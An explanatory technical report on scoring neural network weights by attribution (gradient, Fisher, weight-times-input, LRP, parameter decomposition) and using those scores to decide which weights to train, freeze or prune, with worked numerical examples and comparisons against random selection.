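# Using parameter attribution to choose which weights to update or freeze during neural network training

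## What it means to score a weight and act on the score

A neural network computes its output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. A network's parameters also include biases, which are numbers it adds. A parameter attribution score estimates how much a weight, or a group of weights, matters to a stated behaviour, task or loss. Researchers use these scores to decide which weights to update during training, which to freeze, and which to delete. Their goals include adapting a large model with fewer computing resources, teaching it something new while preserving its existing abilities and safety training, removing specific knowledge, and making the model smaller.

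### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some examples. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales that distance. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

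Some methods use the gradient itself as the score for a task the network has yet to learn. After the network has learned a task, though, the gradient averaged over the training examples is close to zero for every weight, including those the network needs. Scores for learned tasks therefore use quantities that don't cancel out across examples, such as the average squared gradient (the diagonal Fisher) or the size of a weight times the size of the signals it receives.

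Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. Standard fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version is a complete new copy of the model to store. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) point this out in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, where they give the size of each copy as about 500 megabytes for BERT, a language model with thousands of published variants. Memory during training is the bigger obstacle. With Adam, a widely used routine for turning gradients into steps, every byte of trainable weight needs another byte for its gradient and two more for running averages. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, put the practical requirement at 12 to 20 times the memory of the weights alone.

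All this seems excessive for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares the roughly one terabit of weights in a leading model with the gigabit or megabit of data in a typical fine-tuning set. The most popular remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix, trains two thin matrices beside it, and adds their product to the frozen one. Lialin and colleagues put the number of trainable weights at 0.01% to 0.5% of the model's total.

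LoRA involves no scoring, which weakens the case for picking out individual weights to save resources. Graphics processors also handle scattered numbers much less well than solid blocks, and Lialin and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2024, judged unrestricted scattered updates still impractical. They list Sung and colleagues' method as saving disk space, but saving memory only on hardware that supports sparse operations.

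### Attribution to inputs, to data and to weights

"Attribution" has several meanings in machine learning. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by what they credit for a model's output. Input attribution, which they call feature attribution, credits parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. One simple version covers part of an image with a grey square and measures how much the prediction changes. Data attribution credits training examples. Its simplest version leaves one example out, retrains the model, and compares the two models. Component attribution credits parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. All three use much the same techniques, such as disturbing something, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple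 linear model.

Parameter attribution is the most fine-grained form of component attribution, but some methods that appear to do it arguably do something else. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez argue that two established techniques for scoring neurons add up the attributions of the signals arriving at each neuron and ignore what would happen if the weights had other values. Their score averages gradients over many inputs and many nearby settings of the weight. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network, dividing up an output score. Existing versions passed the whole score back to the inputs, so the researchers changed the rule to give the weights a share.

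According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers mostly use component attribution to understand how a trained network produces its outputs. Using the score to guide further training is a harder test of it, because a worthless score should produce a model no better than one trained by updating randomly chosen weights.

Every such score also depends on calibration data, the small set of examples used to compute it. A weight is important only for particular tasks, such as following English instructions or telling cats from lorries, so a different calibration set will give a different ranking.

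### The actions a score can drive

To act on scores, one usually converts them into a mask, a list that marks each weight as trainable (1) or frozen (0). To freeze a weight is to hold it at its current value while others train. The mask then enters the ordinary training step as one extra factor:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update moves the weight to 0.75 when its mask is 1 and leaves it at 0.80 when its mask is 0.

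Sung and colleagues use the mask to update the high-scoring weights and freeze the rest. They trained about 0.5% of the weights in a 330-million-weight BERT model and matched ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) instead freeze the top-scoring half of each weight matrix, column by column, and train the rest.

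The mask can also be a soft gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a weight's update instead of blocking it. Liu and colleagues set the gate to one minus the weight's importance to earlier tasks, so a weight with importance 0.8 gets a fifth of its normal update. With that gate, the weight in the example above would move to 0.79.

Pruning also uses a mask, but it sets the selected weights to zero and removes them from the computation, normally because their scores are low. A frozen weight is not updated, but the network still uses it. Because people describe both procedures as "sparse", Sung and colleagues specify that their network keeps all its weights and only the changes are sparse.

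Researchers can also prune from the other end of the ranking to remove an ability. Payne and colleagues scored the weights of an image classifier on pictures from one of its ten classes and then pruned by those scores. The classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell to zero on the chosen class and was about 0.60 over the whole dataset, which is too low to call the rest of the classifier intact.

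### One score, opposite actions

Sung and colleagues train the high-scoring weights while Yamaguchi and colleagues freeze them, because their calibration data differ. A high score means roughly that changing the weight would change what the network does on the calibration examples. Such a weight is a good candidate for updating if the examples come from a new task, where the network's behaviour needs to change, and for freezing if they come from an old task, where the behaviour needs to stay the same.

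Two methods use the same score, the diagonal Fisher, in opposite ways. Sung and colleagues compute it on the new task and update the highest-scoring weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compute it on the old task and restrain the highest-scoring weights. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss instead of using a mask. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for weights with higher scores.

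*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* addresses the abrupt loss of an earlier task when a network trains on a later one. This happens because the later training changes weights that mattered for the earlier task. In one experiment, a network trained with plain gradient descent on ten Atari games in sequence. Its total performance stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 meant at least human level at every game. Another experiment used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the old task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. When the penalty on each weight depended on its score, the network managed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title and again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly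 less well.

Language models also forget when they are trained on new data. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a chat model with 7 billion weights on ordinary text in languages such as Nepali and Igbo. Full fine-tuning reduced its average performance on English chat and instruction-following tests by 34.1%. A 13-billion-weight version also had an unintended 10.2% drop in its score on a suite of safety tests. Freezing the weights that scored highest on English instructions reduced that drop to 2.0%.

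Results like these should include two measurements, which Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, calls retention (performance on the old task after training) and acquisition (performance on the new one). Retention alone is not enough, because freezing the entire network gives perfect retention without learning the new task.

Results from Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the choice of calibration data matters more than the choice of scoring formula. When they replaced their formula with two others, still computed on English data, average losses on the chat, safety and English-only tests stayed between 3.5% and 4.3%. A competing method, which also trains half the model but picks the weights with the largest gradients on the new language, lost 27.7% on the chat and instruction tests, compared with 5.9% for theirs. That gap is large, but it may not be due to the data alone, because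 the competing method also re-selects its weights during training.

A weight can be important to both the old task and the new one, in which case the score alone doesn't determine whether to update or freeze it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two very similar tasks depended on much the same weights throughout the network. Dissimilar tasks shared fewer weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on summarising and on code completion. The most important weights for the two tasks overlapped little when they trained a separate model on each task, but much more when they trained one model on both tasks in sequence. They conclude that training on the second task reused, and so disturbed, weights the first one needed. That is plausible, but separate training runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the task,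 so the low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks.

Efficient adaptation can also mean training the low-scoring weights. In *Super-Tuning*, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026) used a pruning score to choose which weights to train. Training the low-scoring weights, which pruning would remove, often worked best. They suggest that the model's existing computation depends on the high-scoring weights, which makes changing them risky, or that low-scoring weights tolerate larger learning rates.

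### Whether the score beats a random choice

Throughout this report, the test of a score is whether it selects weights better than choosing the same number at random. If a model with half its weights frozen by score forgets far less than it does under full fine-tuning, the score may not be the reason, because freezing any half of a network limits how far training can move it from its starting point. Similarly, if a model learns a task by updating only a small set of weights chosen by score, the choice may not have mattered. As Kirkpatrick and colleagues note, many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so almost any reasonable subset might be enough. Some researchers include the random comparison in their experiments. For example, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses the diagonal Fisher both to prune weights and to choose which ones to update, with random masking as the baseline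 for each.

So far, choosing which weights to freeze by score has often worked better than choosing them at random, but the advantage is smaller than the headline results suggest. In the 7-billion-weight model of Yamaguchi and colleagues, performance on chat and instruction tests fell by 34.1% without freezing. Freezing random columns reduced that loss to 18.2%, and freezing the highest-scoring columns reduced it to 5.9%, so more than half of the improvement came from freezing columns at all. Aguilar reports a similar pattern on a smaller model. Retention was 0.577 before fine-tuning and 0.356 after fine-tuning with only the attention layers frozen. Also freezing a random selection of about a third of the feed-forward weights raised it to 0.426, and choosing those weights with the best score raised it to 0.511. Another published score, designed for pruning, reached only 0.429, which is no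 better than random selection.

Choosing which weights to train by their scores can work worse than choosing them at random. Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on arithmetic problems. Training the weights with the largest gradients gave 45.75% average accuracy on the smaller model, compared with 54.10% for a random selection. On the larger model, the figures were 76.28% and 77.83%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap on the larger model could easily be noise, though the 8-point gap on the smaller one is less likely to be.

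## How the scores are computed

Most parameter attribution scores use one or more of three quantities: the weight's value, the input it multiplies, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. Different combinations can rank the same weights in opposite orders, even in a neuron with only two weights.

The neuron's weights are 0.1 and 2.0, and one calibration example gives it the inputs 2 and 0.5. Its output is 0.1 × 2 + 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.2. The target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, or 0.72. The gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so it is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for the small weight and 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the large one.

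### Weight magnitude

The absolute value of the weight takes the least compute of the scores. It ranks the large weight first, with a score of 2.0 against 0.1 for the small one. It needs no run of the network and no data, so it gives the same ranking for every task.

Early pruning methods used second derivatives of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a weight. According to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), some later work switched to the weight's magnitude because second derivatives required too much computation in large networks. Magnitude works poorly on language models. When Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used it to delete half the weights of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9%. When they deleted half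 the weights using their own score, which also accounts for each weight's input, accuracy fell to 54.2%.

### Gradient magnitude

Scoring by gradient size reverses the order, giving the small weight 2.4 and the large weight 0.6. The small weight has the larger input, so an equal change to it moves the output four times as far.

With several calibration examples, the scores also depend on how the gradients are combined. Suppose a second example has inputs −2 and 0.5, again with target 0. The output is 0.8 and the gradients are −1.6 and 0.4. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) averages the gradients and then takes the absolute value. That gives 0.4 for the small weight and 0.5 for the large one, because the small weight's two gradients largely cancel. Summing the absolute values across examples instead gives 4.0 and 1.0, so the small weight ranks first again.

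Gradient-based Parameter Selection (GPS) adds up absolute values batch by batch, so its ranking can depend on the batch size. Yang, Wei and Lin (2025), in *GD-FPS*, criticise it for this sensitivity and for its memory use. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the network, from the loss to the weights. Doing this for every weight takes as much memory as full fine-tuning, even though GPS is meant to reduce the resources that fine-tuning needs.

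Scoring can be quick. Sehanobish and Lovering scored the entries of one of the two thin matrices in LoRA adapters and kept everything else frozen. The scoring took less than ten seconds, and using ten examples identified over 90% of the top 10,000 entries found with a hundred.

### The diagonal Fisher

The diagonal Fisher squares each example's gradient before averaging:

diagonal Fisher = average over examples of (gradient of the log-likelihood)²

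For the neuron's first example, the squared gradients are 5.76 and 0.36, so the small weight's score is 16 times the other weight's. The size of the weight is not a factor in the score, as *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) points out. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a small change of a given size to the weights shifts the model's output distribution more in directions with higher Fisher information.

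A weight's Fisher score is the average of its squared gradients, which equals the square of its average gradient plus the variance. Sehanobish and Lovering note that a weight can therefore have a high score because its gradients are large but have opposite signs on different examples. Over the neuron's two examples, the Fisher scores are 4.16 for the small weight and 0.26 for the large one, although the averaged gradient is larger in magnitude for the large weight.

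The choice between the two scores seldom mattered in their experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, LoRA entries chosen by the two scores gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other on all five models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the accuracies were within 3 points of each other in all ten comparisons. The exception was a test of graduate-level science questions, for which they trained only 5,000 entries. Training the entries chosen by the averaged-gradient score raised accuracy from 31.6% to 43.3%, while training those chosen by the Fisher score gave 31.1%.

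The formula above does not specify which output the log-likelihood refers to. The true Fisher averages over all possible outputs, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, while the empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer recorded in the data.

For the example neuron, using half the squared error as the loss amounts to assuming that the target is normally distributed around the output with variance 1. The true Fisher for each weight is then its squared input, which gives 4 and 0.25. The empirical Fisher multiplies these values by the squared error, which gives 5.76 and 0.36, so it depends on the model's error as well as its sensitivity to each weight. If the target had been 1.2, the same as the output, the empirical Fisher would have been zero for both weights, while the true Fisher would still have been 4 and 0.25.

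The difference is smaller for a well-trained classifier. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) argues that the two versions behave alike near an optimum, because the model's probabilities approach the recorded labels. It also says that the true Fisher takes too much computation to be practical, because each example needs several backward passes.

In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), van de Ven tested whether the way the Fisher is computed affects results. An image classifier learned five two-class tasks in sequence under elastic weight consolidation's Fisher-weighted penalty. Final accuracy averaged 84.9% over 30 runs with the true Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% with no penalty. The first two figures each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the penalty clearly helps, but the evidence that the true Fisher works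 better than the empirical one is only suggestive. Computing the true Fisher on 500 examples gave 84.6% and cut total training time from 972 to 668 seconds. Using fewer examples therefore looks like a better way to save time than switching to the empirical Fisher.

Many implementations simplify the calculation further by squaring the combined gradient for a batch instead of each example's gradient, because PyTorch, a widely used programming library, normally returns only the combined one. For the neuron's two examples, this gives 0.64 for the small weight and 1.00 for the large one, which reverses the Fisher ranking. Yet van de Ven's classifier did as well with batches of 128 (83.4%) as with the ordinary empirical Fisher. But on an easier set of digit-recognition tasks, the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the true Fisher did.

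### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam, the training routine described earlier, already stores a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight, which it uses to set step sizes. *Fishers for Free?* proposes using these stored values, which it calls the Squisher, instead of computing the Fisher separately. They differ from the empirical Fisher because Adam squares the gradient after averaging over the batch rather than before, and because its running average includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights had other values. With Adam's default setting, a gradient's influence on the running average falls to about a third of its initial level after 1,000 steps.

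These differences did little harm in six experiments. The Squisher did slightly worse than the Fisher at pruning. It did considerably better in one of two tests of merging several models into one, but the researchers don't consider this a real advantage because merging is unstable. Results were nearly identical when the score decided which half of a fine-tuned model's weights to reset to their earlier values. The Squisher beat a baseline that used no Fisher information in every experiment. Computing the Fisher took from 2.5 seconds to over 14 hours, depending on the experiment, while loading the stored values took less than a second.

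Using Adam's values in place of the Fisher is safest where only the ranking of the scores matters. Elastic weight consolidation also uses the size of the scores, and Adam's values are on a different scale from the Fisher's. In one set of runs on ten image-classification tasks, accuracy was 76.0% with the Fisher. With Adam's values, called the Squisher, it was 75.3% after rescaling and 61.5% without rescaling.

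Developers seldom release Adam's stored values with a model. The values also reflect the data the model has just trained on, so they can't replace calibration on a new task or on a set of safety examples.

### Weight times gradient

A different approach is to estimate the effect of removing a weight. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) defines a weight's importance as the squared change in the loss when that weight is set to zero. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the network for every weight, so the paper approximates it by multiplying the weight by its gradient and squaring the result. This needs only the gradients that training already computes.

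Before squaring, the products for the example neuron are 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 and 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. The large weight now has the larger product, although its gradient is smaller.

In a network this small, the true effect of removing each weight is easy to check. Removing the small weight changes the output to 1.0 and lowers the loss by 0.22, to 0.50, which is close to the estimate of 0.24. Removing the large weight changes the output to 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.70, to 0.02. The estimate of 1.2 for that weight is far too high, since the loss was only 0.72 to begin with and can't fall below zero.

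The estimate fails because it uses a constant gradient as the weight goes to zero. As the large weight shrinks, the output shrinks with it, and the gradient falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The average gradient is 0.35, and 2.0 × 0.35 gives the true figure of 0.70. The small weight changes by only 0.1, and its gradient barely changes, from 2.4 to 2.0.

*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the formula with the correction included:

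change in loss on removal ≈ −weight × gradient + ½ × weight² × second derivative

The second derivative is the rate at which the gradient changes. Here it equals the squared input, so it is 4 for the small weight and 0.25 for the large one. The correction adds 0.02 and 0.50 to their respective estimates, giving exactly 0.22 and 0.70. The results are exact only because this loss is quadratic. Since the correction grows with the square of the weight, the uncorrected estimate is least reliable for large weights.

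Second derivatives are demanding to compute, and Molchanov and colleagues ran out of memory for them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The uncorrected estimate still had a rank correlation above 93% there with a reliable measure of true importance, though this was for whole filters in image networks, not single weights.

*Fishers for Free?* describes another way to reduce the computation. It replaces the second derivative with the diagonal Fisher and scores each weight by ½ × weight² × Fisher. This assumes training has brought the average gradient to zero, so only the correction term remains. With the true Fisher, the example neuron's weights score 0.02 and 0.50. The large weight scores higher because the formula multiplies the Fisher by the squared weight.

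The assumption of a zero gradient is doubtful for language models. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that the calibration data usually come from outside the training set, so the gradient on them isn't zero and the first term is usable. It also warns that tiny changes to the weights shift the gradients, which makes the choice of weights unstable.

Squaring the score removes its sign, so it no longer shows whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss. In the example, removing either weight lowers the loss, but a squared score would protect the large weight because removing it has a large effect. Molchanov and colleagues still found that squared scores matched true importance better than signed scores did. Related scores adapt the product to other purposes. Loss change allocation multiplies the gradient by the distance a weight moved in a training step, and WAGLE, an unlearning score, adds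 a term for the knowledge the model should keep.

### Weight times input

Multiplying a weight by its input gives its share of the neuron's output, without any gradient. Sun and colleagues call their version Wanda:

score = |weight| × norm of its input over the calibration text

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. For the neuron's first example, the scores are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0.

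Sun and colleagues designed the score to account for a few unusually large internal signals in large language models. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, these signals are about 100 times larger than the rest, and deleting them ruins the model's predictions. A small weight attached to one of them therefore matters a great deal. If the small weight's input were 200 instead of 2, its score would be 20, well above the large weight's, but ranking by magnitude would still put it last.

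Wanda also compares each weight only with the others feeding the same neuron. In language models, this worked better than comparing across a whole layer, but in image classifiers it did not. Wanda needs only one forward pass over 128 stretches of text, and computing the scores can be 300 times faster than in SparseGPT, a more elaborate pruning method that inverts a matrix for each layer.

Yang and colleagues use nearly the same formula to choose which weights to train. Their feedforward parameter selection averages |weight| × |input| over data from the new task. They worry that this favours weights whose inputs are large on any data, so their full method, GD-FPS, scores by growth instead:

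score = |weight| × (average input size on the new task ÷ average input size on the pretraining data − 1)

Suppose the neuron's inputs had average sizes of 1 and 0.5 in pretraining and now have sizes of 2 and 0.5. The small weight's input has doubled, so its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The large weight's input hasn't changed, so its score is zero. The selection stage used nearly 18 times less peak memory than GPS and ran over 2.7 times faster. However, the method needs a sample of the pretraining data (12,800 images in the experiments), which many users of a released model won't have.

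Because these scores don't use gradients, they don't reflect whether a neuron's output helps or harms the result. If the neuron's target were 1.2, its error would be zero, and so would weight times gradient, but weight times input would still be 0.2 and 1.0.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation for weights

LRP also measures contribution, but it traces the contribution through to the network's final output. The relevance that Liu and colleagues divide up starts as the score the model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that it predicts next. In a linear layer, each output is a sum of inputs times weights, plus a bias. For one such output, the rule is:

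relevance of a weight = ½ × weight × input × (relevance of the output ÷ output)

The rule divides the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the input, which is why the formula includes a half. A bias is not multiplied by an input, so it receives its full share, bias × (relevance ÷ output). When a weight is used at many positions in a text, its relevance is the sum over all of them.

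If the example neuron is the whole network, the relevance to distribute is its output, 1.2. The weights receive 0.1 and 0.5, and their inputs receive the same amounts. These four shares add up to 1.2 because the rule conserves relevance, meaning that the relevance of the inputs, weights and biases always sums to the relevance of the output. Conservation does not guarantee that a weight's share matches the effect of removing that weight.

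For a single neuron, each weight's share is half of the weight times its input. In a deep network, this is also multiplied by the ratio of the neuron's relevance to its output, which carries information back from later layers. The ratio can make the shares too large when a neuron's positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For example, if the terms are 1.0 and −0.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 gives the two weights shares of 5 and −4.5. The halving also compounds over successive multiplications. In the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, the constant is a half for the output matrix and a quarter for the value matrix, so raw scores from different matrices aren't directly comparable.

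### Sensitivity and contribution

For the neuron's first example, the scores and the true effect of removal compare as follows.

| Score | Small weight (0.1) | Large weight (2.0) | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 2.0 | Nothing but the weights |
| Gradient magnitude | 2.4 | 0.6 | Forward and backward pass |
| Empirical Fisher | 5.76 | 0.36 | Forward and backward pass for each example |
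| Weight × gradient | 0.24 | 1.2 | Forward and backward pass |
| Weight × input | 0.2 | 1.0 | Forward pass |
| LRP | 0.1 | 0.5 | Forward pass and backward relevance pass |
| True fall in loss on removal | 0.22 | 0.70 | A separate run for each weight |

Gradient magnitude and the diagonal Fisher are sensitivity scores, which measure the effect of a slight change to a weight. Weight times gradient, weight times input and LRP are contribution scores, which measure how much the weight's current value adds to the output or the loss. Weight magnitude is a crude contribution score that treats all inputs as equal. Both rankings are valid, with the small weight first for sensitivity and the large weight first for contribution.

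The better score depends on how the weight will change. Pruning sets a weight to zero, so contribution is the natural measure. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, which favours sensitivity when deciding what to freeze. Aguilar makes much the same distinction with the terms "removal-value" and "drift-value". The two scores can differ greatly for a weight that is currently zero. The LoRA matrix that Sehanobish and Lovering scored starts as all zeros, so every contribution score for its entries would be zero, yet some of those entries are well worth training.

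### Scoring heads and blocks

Some methods score larger units, such as attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) or whole blocks of layers. Activation patching replaces a unit's output during a run and measures how the result changes. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average output or a random value, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The choice matters because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from that unit.

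Patching takes one run per unit, which is feasible for a few hundred heads but not for billions of weights. The gradient approximation, attribution patching, estimates the effect for all units from a single backward pass:

estimated change in loss = (replacement − actual output) × gradient with respect to the output

Replacing the example neuron's output of 1.2 with zero gives an estimated change in the loss of −1.2 × 1.2 = −1.44. The true change is −0.72, so the estimate is double what it should be, for the same reason as before. The estimate's magnitude equals the sum of the two weight-times-gradient scores, 0.24 + 1.2. Molchanov and colleagues use this identity to score whole neurons by attaching a "gate", a multiplier fixed at 1, to each neuron and taking the gate's gradient. The true effects don't add up this way. Removing the weights separately lowers the loss by 0.22 and 0.70, which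 sums to 0.92, but removing both lowers it by only 0.72.

The approximation can also miss an important unit. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), it works reasonably well in general but becomes unreliable when gradients are very small. This happens when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position. Slightly changing the input that holds the attention there then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even if removing that input would change the output a great deal.

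### Scoring directions in weight space

The scores described so far apply to single weights or fixed groups of weights. These may be the wrong units to score, because a computation may be spread over many weights, each of which may also take part in other computations. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve any number of weights, and scores those components.

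The example neuron's weights can be written as (0.1, 2.0) = (0.1, −0.4) + (0, 2.4). For the inputs 2 and 0.5, the component (0.1, −0.4) contributes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the component (0, 2.4) contributes the whole output of 1.2. Deleting either weight would change the output for these inputs. Deleting the component (0.1, −0.4) would not, although that component may be essential for other inputs.

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for a good split. Braun and colleagues' version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then trains the top-scoring ones to reproduce the network's output on their own. It recovered the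 known computations in several toy networks, including one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the training settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation this requires by splitting each weight matrix into pieces that each detect one pattern in the input and write one pattern to the output. Their method, SPD, also drops gradient attribution, which they consider a poor guide to real effects. Instead, it trains a small predictor of how much of each piece can be deleted on a given input, and tests the predictions by deleting random amounts of the pieces. SPD handled only toy networks, though harder ones than APD could.

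*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a small language model with 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose deletion does the most damage, rather than relying only on random deletions. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Keeping only the pieces that mattered raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The importance scores are also far from foolproof, since a long enough search still found deletions of "unimportant" pieces that wrecked the model's predictions.

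None of the three papers uses its scores to decide which weights to train. The APD paper suggests that decomposition could make model editing and unlearning easier, and the VPD paper reports one manual edit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley face, and changed what it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

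The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit, but other text more. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. They propose two uses in training, but have not reported trying either. One is to confine a LoRA adapter to the directions of chosen pieces. The other is to express each gradient step in terms of the pieces to see what the model learns from it.

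## Turning scores into a training rule

To turn scores into a training rule, researchers have to choose what to rank, how much to select, how to compare layers, and whether to block updates or only shrink them. Two coding mistakes are easy to make and can cancel the rule without producing an error message.

### The unit

The smallest unit that can be updated or frozen is a single weight, and larger ones are a column of a weight matrix, a neuron, an attention head and a whole layer. Single weights allow the most precise selection, but the program has to record the position of each one. Larger units need less bookkeeping, but they include low-scoring weights along with high-scoring ones. Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, criticise an earlier method, HAT, for this. HAT protects old tasks by freezing neurons and every weight feeding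 into them, leaving fewer trainable weights as tasks accumulate.

Selecting single weights may work only slightly better than selecting whole columns or blocks. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, trained a language model with 130 million weights from scratch while skipping a random half of the updates at each step. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 21.73 when they masked single weights, 21.78 for columns and 21.81 for larger blocks, compared with 22.64 without masking. These masks were random, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how much less useful attribution scores become when they are assigned to whole columns.

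### The budget

The budget is the share of weights to train or freeze. In *GEM*, Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) trained between 0.01% and 0.5% of the 2.7 billion weights in Phi-2. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was slightly higher when they trained 0.1% of the weights than with full fine-tuning, but it fell sharply with smaller budgets. On school mathematics problems, however, training 0.1% of the weights gave 48.8% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for full fine-tuning, so harder tasks may need larger budgets.

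The number of trainable weights may matter more than the percentage. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly chosen weights in models of several sizes. When they cut the share of weights trained from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average score fell from 62.1 to 57.0 for a 125-million-weight model, but only from 75.8 to 75.2 for a 13-billion-weight model. In the larger model, 0.001% is about 130,000 weights, roughly as many as 0.1% of the smaller one.

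The share of weights frozen varies even more. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in stages on mathematics, logic, code and chat, and froze the weights with the largest running averages of squared gradients. Freezing 1% worked best, while freezing 2% or more left the model too rigid. The source-shielding method described earlier froze 50%. The tasks and models differ, so neither figure is a safe default.

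### Ranking across the network or within each layer

Ranking all the network's weights together assigns the budget to the highest-scoring weights, whichever layers they are in. When the scores are raw gradients, this favours some layers for reasons unrelated to their importance.

Ranking weights by squared gradient can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by a second. If the input and both weights are 1, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, both gradients are 1. Changing the first weight to 10 and the second to 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input, but the gradients become 0.1 and 10, because each weight's gradient includes the other weight as a factor. The second weight's squared gradient is now 10,000 times the first's. In a deep network, gradients pass back through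 many layers that each rescale them, so their typical size can differ greatly between layers.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids this problem, since the product is 1 for both weights in either version of the chain. Kang and colleagues instead divide the gradient by the weight, to favour weights that will change most relative to their current size. They call this ratio scale-invariant, but in the rescaled chain it is 0.01 for the first weight and 100 for the second, which is a wider gap than the one between their gradients.

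One remedy is to give every layer the same quota. Another is to put each layer's scores on a common scale before ranking them together. Lin and colleagues use:

normalised score = (score − lowest in layer) ÷ (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

On an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model, this gave an average task score of 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.82 for equal quotas and 7.71 for a global ranking of raw scores. The paper also reports 7.83 for its method without normalisation, which appears to be the same as the global ranking of raw scores, so it is unclear whether that ranking or equal quotas is better. The normalisation formula is sensitive to outliers. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but if the layer also contains a score of 101, they become 0, 0.01 and 0.02.

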